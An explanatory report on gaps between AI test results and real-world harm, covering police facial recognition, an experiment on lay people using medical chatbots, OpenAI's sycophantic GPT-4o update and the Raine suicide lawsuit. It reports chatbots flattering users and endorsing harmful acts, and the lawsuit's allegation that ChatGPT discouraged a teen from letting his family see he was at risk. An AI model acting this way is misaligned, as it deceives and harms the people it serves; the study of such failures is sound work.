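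The evidence is good on three of the four questions for tracing a harm to a test. The setting added the possibility that the culprit was absent, a long list of candidates and, in Detroit, a lineup. The harm was arrest and sometimes jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges, which supports the claims of innocence. There is also good evidence on whether a fuller test would have helped. White and colleagues had measured examiners' errors five years before the Williams arrest, and Argueta and colleagues later found that lookalikes affect witnesses.

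The link between these cases and test results is weak. NIST evaluates prototypes that may differ from the versions police use, and there is little evidence that officers in Detroit or Fargo relied on a benchmark score. Reno comes closest, since filings by the city's lawyers suggest that police considered the casino's software "so reliable" that they asked the casino to help identify suspects. That shows police trusted the software's accuracy, but not that their trust came from a test.

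The Williams arrest is best described as a procedural failure that an evaluation of the whole procedure could have exposed. If the complaint is accurate, the Lipps arrest was almost entirely a procedural failure, because the detective could have checked where Lipps was when the thefts occurred.

A police force could run the missing test on solved cases by removing the culprit's photos from the database, repeating the search, and counting how often an examiner still names someone and a witness then picks that person. For a check that would also work in live cases, Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who had already died. Each time an examiner chose one of these faces, the force could record the error without arresting anyone.

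## Medical chatbots used by people without medical training

Someone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain usually has no professional to check the answer, whereas a nurse can question a sepsis alert and a detective can check a facial recognition match before making an arrest. The chatbot user also has to supply the information the chatbot works from, and then decide whether to call an ambulance, book an appointment or wait.

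*CARE-Bench* (2026), which introduces a test of medical chatbots, cites a poll from the same year in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

Language models score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, but an exam question supplies all the relevant facts about the patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people have to describe the problem themselves. Andrew Bean, the lead author, also led the review of 445 benchmarks that found few realistic tasks.

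### The experiment

Between 21 August and 14 October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through an online platform and paid them £2.25 each. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, revising each until they agreed on what the patient should do. Participants had to imagine being the patient. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very bad headache while at the cinema with friends. The scenarios included irrelevant details, such as the subject of the student's degree, so participants had to work out what mattered.

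The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person completed at most two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers.

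Participants first chose the healthcare service they needed from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a GP, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They then named the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the plausible conditions for each scenario. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one of these conditions.

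### Where the correct suggestions disappeared

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares how often a relevant condition came up in that test, in the models' conversations with participants, and in participants' final answers.

| Model | Model alone | Model in conversation | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Below 34.5% |
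| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Below 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Below 34.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of tests without a participant, but in only 69% of conversations with one. Participants named a relevant condition in at most 34% of their final answers. Some may have known the answer without the chatbot's help, so more participants could have left out a correct suggestion than these figures imply.

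To explain the losses, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message was incomplete. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of these 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In the other nine, the model never received the missing details. Nine in 30 is close to the share of correct suggestions lost at this stage, but the sample is too small to show that incomplete messages explain the whole loss.

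The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail. In two others, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

The best-known example involves two participants who described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. The model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, contrasts one participant's "worst headache ever" with the other's "terrible" headache. But only the participant who wrote "worst headache ever" also said that it had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is an important sign of this kind of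 bleed, and a doctor would have asked how the headache started. The example therefore shows the danger of an incomplete message at least as clearly as it shows the model's inconsistency.

Judging conversations like these is partly subjective. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two independent raters assessed the models' communication skills in 12 conversations from the same experiment. When a model failed to reply, one rater interpreted this as a technical fault and the other as hostile behaviour.

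The second loss, between the conversation and the final answer, was larger. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. They therefore chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

Suppose a chatbot replies that a headache could be a migraine, tension or bleeding on the brain. A doctor knows which of these fits a stiff neck and which to rule out first. A patient without that knowledge may have to judge by the reply's tone, and one participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". The layout of a reply can also make it harder to use. *CARE-Bench* describes a reply to a dizzy user that left the one thing the user needed to act on, a request for more information, until the very end. Physicians in *First, do NOHARM*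 (2025) also left out many appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them.

### Worse at naming the condition, no different at choosing what to do

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition less often than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. This implies that the control group succeeded a little under half the time. The control group was also 1.57 times more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

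The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. Participants overall chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With 600 answers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of three or four percentage points in either direction. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

Choosing what to do matters more for safety than identifying the illness. A patient who goes to hospital can get a diagnosis there, while one who correctly suspects a serious illness but stays at home may not get treatment in time. The models were also much weaker at this choice. On their own, they chose correctly only 56.3% of the time on average, and Llama 3, at 48.8%, was not significantly better than the people who used it. The fall from 95% to 34% is in identifying what might be wrong, and does not mean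 that chatbots made people's decisions worse.

Bean and colleagues claim in their web summary that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. They found this in their experiment for naming the condition, but not for choosing what to do.

The participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to family and friends for medical purposes. A developer who relied on user satisfaction would have seen no sign of a problem.

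### Two tests that failed to predict the results

Bean and colleagues also checked whether simpler tests could have predicted how well people would do with the models. They started with MedQA, a widely used benchmark of licensing-exam questions. They selected the 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios, so a difference in subject matter could not easily explain a difference in scores. The models mostly passed, with scores above 60%. But in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions that matched a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the participants who used it got that scenario right.

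Across the scenarios, MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results. Noise may explain part of this, since some topics had very few questions. Tinnitus had only six, so a single answer could change a model's score on that topic by about 17 percentage points. Even so, the finding seriously weakens the case for using exam results to show that a chatbot is safe for the public.

The other test replaced the participants with simulated users. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models. They ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, for 300 conversations in total. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, doing better than the real participants on both.

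A developer could allow for scores that were always too high by the same amount. To do that, she would need the scenarios that were hard for simulated users to be hard for real people too. The researchers checked this by fitting a straight line for each model, with one point for each scenario:

real participants' accuracy = a + b × simulated users' accuracy

The number b is the regression coefficient. Suppose simulated users name a relevant condition 80% of the time for gallstones and 40% of the time for pneumonia. If b is 1, the line predicts that real participants will also do 40 percentage points better on gallstones. If b is 0.33, it predicts a difference of about 13 points. If b is 0, it predicts the same result for both conditions, so the simulated scores don't help the developer find the scenarios where real people will have trouble.

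| Model | Coefficient for choosing what to do | Coefficient for naming a condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulated scores were weakly related to people's choices about what to do and had no visible relation to how often they named the right conditions. The margins of error are wide because there were only ten scenarios. For Command R+, the slope for naming conditions could be as high as 0.50. Each scenario was also run only ten times, which leaves some chance variation in the simulated scores and tends to pull the slopes toward zero. Even so, the upper end of every range for naming conditions is well below 1.

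The simulated users were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in all ten runs or in none. GPT-4o played every patient and did not reproduce the variety of the 1,298 people, some of whom asked the chatbot leading questions. One withheld symptoms to test it.

Developers still rely on simulated conversations to test medical chatbots. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that guides users through 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. In 37,200 tests with simulated conversations, it chose the right path through the flowcharts 99.1% of the time. The score shows that the software can interpret simulated replies, but not whether a worried person would reply that way or follow the advice at the end.

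### What an experiment with invented patients can show

The comparison with the control group is strong evidence because the researchers assigned participants at random and published their plan for the comparison in advance, and similar numbers of people dropped out of each group. They added the tests without human participants later to help explain the results, so they could choose those methods after seeing the data. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap somewhat. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, so a model that listed many possibilities had more chances to be right than a participant who listed one.

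None of the participants was ill, so there is no harm to trace. Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford University that evaluates AI, says in CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up case. It is hard to say which way this would change the results. The participants had a clear account of the symptoms in front of them, which a frightened person with a headache does not. On the other hand, someone in pain can say where it hurts when the chatbot asks, and has a stronger reason to get the answer right than participants who were paid £2.25.

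Some evidence suggests that people also send chatbots incomplete messages outside the experiment. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analysed real health conversations with chatbots and found that users may leave out context without meaning to, which can lead to misleading replies. Users also ask leading questions, which can prompt a model to agree with them. The paper did not examine how the replies affected what users did next, so it supports the explanation for the first loss but not the second.

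The most common criticism is that the models are out of date. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNA Lifestyle that the company had phased out the model in the study and that its current models were significantly better at answering health questions. The spokesperson cited internal data showing fewer invented facts and fewer errors in potentially urgent situations. Better answers could help people choose what to do, an area where the 2024 models had plenty of room to improve. But those models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could raise that figure by only about five percentage points. To recover most of the loss, a newer model would have to get missing facts from its users and make clear which of its suggestions mattered.

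### Has the gap narrowed?

There is not yet good evidence either way. Most studies of newer models test them without lay users, and the most encouraging study with real patients had no comparison group.

In an earlier trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had lay people judge how urgently a case needed care before and after consulting either a language model or a symptom checker, an app that suggests diagnoses or a level of care based on the symptoms users enter. Accuracy barely changed with the language model, from 54.8% to 54.2%, but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with the symptom checker. The language model result agrees with the Oxford experiment, while the symptom checker result shows that software can improve these decisions. The app may have done better because symptom checkers traditionally guide users through structured questions,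 but the researchers had also chosen a high-performing one. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of earlier studies, found that average accuracy for such apps ranged from 26% to 88%.

One of the doctors behind the Oxford experiment answers the criticism about old models in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, arguing that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. The studies do show continuing problems with triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. The best, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. But the researchers gave the cases directly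 to the models, so they didn't test whether newer models communicate better with patients.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, in January 2026. In a widely reported test, researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions. According to *CARE-Bench*, it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* lists diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, among the emergencies it missed.

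These error rates may reflect the test as much as the product. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave six leading models the four cases behind the headline figure for emergencies. In the original format, the models' advice was not urgent enough 17% of the time. The rate rose to 50% when patients' messages were in more natural language and the models replied in free text, but it was 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter. All the free-text "misses" advised the patient to get care the same day, and most were provisional plans that depended on what the patient said next. A test that ends after one reply can't show whether the next reply would have sent the patient to hospital. Four cases are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they show that the format can change the result.

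Google's AMIE, a chatbot designed for medical conversations, takes the patient's history before suggesting diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested it on real patients with urgent concerns at an academic primary care practice. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses and its plans for care were similar in overall quality to those of the practice's doctors, although it could not see the patients' medical records. This is better evidence than an exam score, and it suggests that a chatbot built to ask questions can get much of the information it needs from people who are ill.

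Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation with the chatbot, AMIE, and never had to stop one on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The study was small, however, and by the rule of three, no stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The study took place at one hospital, and Google's parent company paid for it. The patients had also already sought care, so the study did not test whether AMIE could persuade someone at home that a headache was an emergency.

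Larger trials with lay people should give a clearer answer. In China, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration* enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. It compares DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, with a search engine. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* lists a trial in Lahore as recruiting. That trial tests a structured chatbot against a standard one. Its designers aim to correct the two problems from the Oxford experiment, where people described their symptoms incompletely and interpreted the advice poorly.

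A trial that uses invented cases will not show how sick people fare, even if it is large. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symptom checkers* that researchers should recruit people before they fall ill, then have them record their symptoms and the care they use. Records of ordinary use are easier to collect but less informative. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* examined 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a public website that offers both a questionnaire and a chatbot. The logs contain the users' symptoms, the advice they received and what they said they would do next. Researchers would also need to know what was wrong with those users and whether they went to a doctor to find out whether the advice was right.

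## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and flattered its users

Users in the Oxford experiment approved of GPT-4o even though it had not helped them choose what to do. About six months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, partly because trial users liked it. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of the truth or their own interests. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout.

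The main source for what happened is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had little to gain from admitting these mistakes, so its account of them is fairly credible. But it did not give test scores, the number of trial users or a figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become, and outsiders cannot check the rest of its account.

### How the training changed

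OpenAI updates the model in ChatGPT by training it further. The model first learns from examples of ideal replies. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes replies to prompts, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. Some signals reflect whether a reply is correct or safe, and others whether users like it.

OpenAI combined several changes in the April update to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

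Suppose Maya owes her brother £300, has ignored his messages for two months and asks a chatbot whether he is hounding her. A candid reply points out that he has every right to ask for his money. A flattering reply tells her that she is right to protect her peace of mind. The main reward signal favours the candid reply by 0.80 to 0.60, but users' ratings favour the flattering one by 0.90 to 0.50. If the ratings have a weight of w, the total reward for each reply is:

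total = (1 − w) × main reward + w × rating reward

| Reply | Ratings count for 0% | Ratings count for 20% | Ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply scores higher once w is more than a third. A change that gave the ratings 20% of the weight would look harmless, as would another change of the same size, but together they would train the model to flatter Maya. OpenAI has not published its real weights or reported an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

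### What the four checks showed

One of OpenAI's four checks on the update was a set of offline evaluations, which score a model on stored test items without live users. They covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI knew about the problem and its published rules for model behavior already discouraged it. Some of its researchers were studying related issues, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

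OpenAI's safety evaluations mostly tested for harm by malicious users. Maya is not malicious, and the flattering reply would pass such a test. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but a model can handle those well and still be too agreeable about a family quarrel. The company reserves red teaming for frontier models and risky new products. It expected this update to be fairly subtle, so a red team may never have tested it.

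In the spot checks, experienced staff talked with the model to judge how it behaved. They did not explicitly raise sycophancy, but some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off.

The last check was an A/B test, in which some users get a new version and others keep the old one. OpenAI compares users' ratings, their preferences between side-by-side replies, and how they use the product. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

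OpenAI weighed these favourable results against the testers' unease and decided to launch, which it later described as the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) considers the company's biggest mistake to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. The release was therefore partly a failure to heed the testers' evidence.

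Still, the warning was vague. A tester who says a model feels off has not predicted that it will encourage people to ignore their relatives. OpenAI also does not report how often testers had similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out well. If they usually had doubts, the decision to launch was easier to defend at the time than it looks now.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

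### Real users, but the wrong measure

This case fits poorly with the argument that tests fail because they leave out social context. The A/B test had real users try the product on their own problems, which almost no benchmark does, and the results still supported release.

The test didn't measure what happened after people rated a reply. If Maya gives the flattering reply a thumbs-up, the test counts it as a success, even though her brother is still waiting for his £300 and can't rate the reply. OpenAI was using approval as a proxy for benefit, much as the hospital software used spending as a proxy for illness.

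In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would instead give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This would help with flattery that people tire of. But Maya might stay satisfied with the chatbot for a year while she and her brother stop speaking, so satisfaction would be a poor guide however long OpenAI measured it.

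Lack of time cannot fully explain why testing missed the problem, since OpenAI recognised it within two days of completing the rollout. Either the wider public noticed something that the trial users had missed, or the trial users noticed it too and their ratings did not show it. OpenAI says its A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. Reviewers looking for sycophancy in a sample of the trial conversations would probably have found it before launch, but they could not have learned from the text alone how the flattery affected users or their relatives.

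### What flattery does to people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

The researchers used 11,587 prompts, including 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. This selection made the human rate zero, but the researchers report that the finding held with other baselines, such as the judgements of online workers.

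The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. That rate leaves out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the act. For a typical model, the rate is based on 1,432 replies to a set of 6,560 statements, so clear endorsements probably made up only about a tenth of all replies. Some of the other replies may have implied approval. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng et al., 2025) reports similar results when the researchers counted implicit approval as well.

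They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot, which the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

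| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The differences between the sycophantic group and the other group were smallest in the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the other group. The researchers call this comparison exploratory, but it is useful because it records what people wrote instead of how they rated themselves.

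In all three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% better and were more inclined to return for similar advice. A company that looked only at these measures would have chosen the sycophantic version every time. The experiments therefore resemble OpenAI's A/B test, except that participants also answered questions about the dispute, and those answers favored the non-sycophantic version.

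Simple remedies did not help. A warm, human-like reply had no more effect on people's judgements than a neutral one with the same content. Participants trusted a reply less when told that it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Many described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". The sycophantic replies may have swayed people partly because they were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

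An important weakness of the experiments is that they had no neutral condition. They compared approval with disapproval, so they cannot separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. In the live chat experiment, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more sure of themselves. That experiment also focused on relatively low-stakes conflicts to avoid causing distress. It covered a single conversation and recorded what people said they intended to do, so it does not show how months of use would affect a friendship.

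Given these results, the April update probably affected some users' judgement, but OpenAI's account does not identify anyone the update injured. Families have sued the company over deaths they link to ChatGPT, but Business Standard points out that research of this kind does not prove that sycophancy caused a particular death.

### Warmth can also cost accuracy

Cheng and colleagues controlled the content of each reply in their experiments, so a warmer tone could not make the advice worse. But training a model to sound warmer may change both the tone and the content of its replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. Bengio and colleagues cited this study as evidence of an evaluation gap.

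The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They then tested the original and retrained models on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. In some tests they added a sentence in which the user expressed an emotion or a mistaken belief.

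| What the user's message contains | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Bengio and colleagues quote a range from the abstract that is higher than the average for questions alone. That range seems to apply to particular models and conditions.

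To check whether any further training would have had the same effect, the researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style. The error rates of these models ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the originals to 13 points below. The warm models' replies were also shorter, but this explained little of the difference. Warmth is therefore the most likely cause, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

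The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. But the tests that revealed the errors are popular benchmarks too. On medical questions with no emotion or mistaken belief added, the warm models' error rate was 8.6 points higher. A developer could have found most of the problem by choosing a different benchmark. Having the user express sadness in the questions would have revealed another 4.5 points of error on average.

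Ibrahim and colleagues did not reproduce OpenAI's update. They trained models on rewritten examples, while OpenAI's update used rewards from user ratings. When they only instructed models to be warm, the effect was smaller and less consistent. Companies may use more sophisticated training that avoids some of the loss, and users may rarely send messages that combine a factual question with an emotion and a mistaken belief. Training for warmth may also have other harmful effects. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that it made models easier to trick into producing harmful output, which Ibrahim and colleagues had not found on their own set of harmful requests.

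### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B results look good and the evidence of a problem is a tester's judgement. It said it would give more weight to spot checks, improve its offline and A/B tests, and add sycophancy evaluations to the release process. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

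At least one of these promises led to published results. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model that August, reports that GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy in an offline test with fixed messages, while the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, the kind of check that was missing in April. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

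The card does not report GPT-4o's starting rate of sycophancy. A 69% fall would leave about 3% of replies sycophantic if the starting rate was 10%, or about 0.3% if it was 1%. The comparison is also with the most recent GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI withdrew, so it does not show whether the new tests would have stopped the April release.

OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, considers the reduction in sycophancy a large improvement in the short term, but he worries that training against obvious flattery could eventually teach models to flatter people without their noticing. He does not offer evidence that this has happened. If he is right, a test that scores the text of replies might miss the subtler flattery, but an experiment like the one in *Science* could still detect its effects on people.

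The commercial pressure to make models warmer continued. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a user on OpenAI's forum quotes OpenAI's announcement that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because people had found it too formal. OpenAI said in the announcement that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but gave no figures.

OpenAI's later reports cover some related problems. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published in October 2025, introduced a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. *GPT-5.5 System Card* describes a method for estimating how often the model produces forbidden content in conversations that resemble ordinary use. The method could also measure how common sycophancy is, but flattery like Maya's is not forbidden content.

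OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than its predecessor on tests of emotional reliance in long conversations with simulated users. These tests measure the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's safety policies. They cannot measure whether a person becomes dependent on the chatbot, because the users are simulated. The card's sections on model safety, health and hallucinations do not give a separate score for sycophancy.

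## Long conversations with people in distress

A single-turn test sends one message and scores one reply, so it covers only the start of a conversation. Later replies can be unsafe even if the first is safe, because a language model bases each reply on the new message, the earlier messages, its own earlier replies and any notes the product has stored from previous chats. The same question can therefore get a different reply two hundred messages into a conversation than at the start.

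Longer conversations would carry more risk even if earlier messages had no influence on later replies. If each reply has a 1% chance of being unsafe and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in n replies is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 replies, 40% for 50 and 95% for 300. Real failures probably cluster, so most users would see fewer than this suggests and a few would see many more.

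Signs of danger may also be visible only when several messages are read together. Suppose Tom tells a chatbot on Monday that he can't see a future for himself. On Thursday, in a new chat, he asks how to find a good home for his dog, and the chatbot gives him a cheerful list of rehoming charities. A tester who saw only Thursday's message would rightly mark the reply as safe. A friend who knew about Monday would ask Tom why he was giving up the dog, because the two messages together could mean he is considering suicide.

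If Tom comes to depend on the chatbot, he will send it more messages and may talk less to the friend. He then receives more replies that could go wrong, and fewer people can notice that he is in trouble.

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but break OpenAI's rules many messages later. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers, the programs that decide what to block, had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. It did not give failure rates or indicate how long a conversation has to be before the problem starts.

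### The Raine lawsuit

On the day OpenAI published that post, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in California. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of using ChatGPT. The account in their *First Amended Complaint* is a set of allegations.

According to the complaint, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and gradually began to confide in it. He spent less than an hour a day on it in December and nearly four hours a day by March. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. It estimated the probability of such content at above 50% for 181 of them and above 90% for 23. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The Raines allege that OpenAI never stopped a conversation.

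A rule that acted only on scores above 90% would have responded to 6% of the flagged messages, while counting flags per week would have revealed a roughly seven- to tenfold rise. To judge whether the weekly count would make a good alarm, OpenAI would also need to know how many people with 20 flags a week are writing a novel, training as counsellors or describing an illness they recovered from.

The last image Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, according to the complaint, although he had mentioned suicide 213 times by then. A score for one image cannot reflect months of messages, which may explain the zero, but the moderation tool may also have misclassified the image. The complaint cites OpenAI documentation that puts the tool's accuracy in detecting self-harm content at up to 99.8%. That figure does not measure how well the tool recognises a person in danger over several months.

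ChatGPT carried some information from one chat to the next. According to the complaint, a memory feature, switched on by default, stored Adam's age, beliefs and tastes, and that he regarded ChatGPT as his main support. His parents argue that OpenAI used this information to keep him engaged but did not treat the growing evidence of danger as an emergency. They also allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family see that he was at risk.

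The complaint blames OpenAI's rules as well as its testing. Until May 2024, those rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. New rules then required it to give distressed users space to feel heard, offer crisis resources and stay in the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section that called for extra care, but still forbade the model to encourage or enable it. If staying in the conversation was harmful, testing whether replies followed the rules could not have revealed that.

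The Raines point out that Adam's use rose sharply after the February change. The timing is weak evidence that the change caused the rise, since a worsening crisis could also have led him to use ChatGPT more.

### What OpenAI had tested

The Raines claim that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o's safety "almost entirely" with isolated prompts. They infer this from results OpenAI published with GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on single-prompt requests for self-harm instructions but 73.5% on such requests in longer dialogues.

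OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety report for two other models, confirms both figures. It compares a standard test with a newer one whose conversations are closer to real use and mostly have several turns. The scores are the share of replies that language models graded as not unsafe.

| Type of request to GPT-4o | Standard test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, expressing intent | 100% | 84.9% |
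| Self-harm, asking for instructions | 100% | 73.5% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 100% | 63.3% |

The perfect scores were a poor guide to how the models would perform in harder conversations. OpenAI says in the card that its recent models scored so close to the maximum on the standard test that it no longer gave a useful signal. But the newer test was also designed to be harder, so the drop in scores does not show how much a conversation's length alone worsens a model's responses. To find that out, a tester would have to make the same request at the start of a conversation and again after many messages.

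The Raines' claim depends heavily on the word "almost". According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red teamers tested the model on topics that included self-harm. Only the first of four phases, with ten people, was limited to single-turn conversations, so OpenAI did try longer exchanges. However, the red teaming concentrated on voice features and ran until late June 2024, about six weeks after GPT-4o's launch on 13 May. A tester's session is also very different from seven months of use by a lonely teenager.

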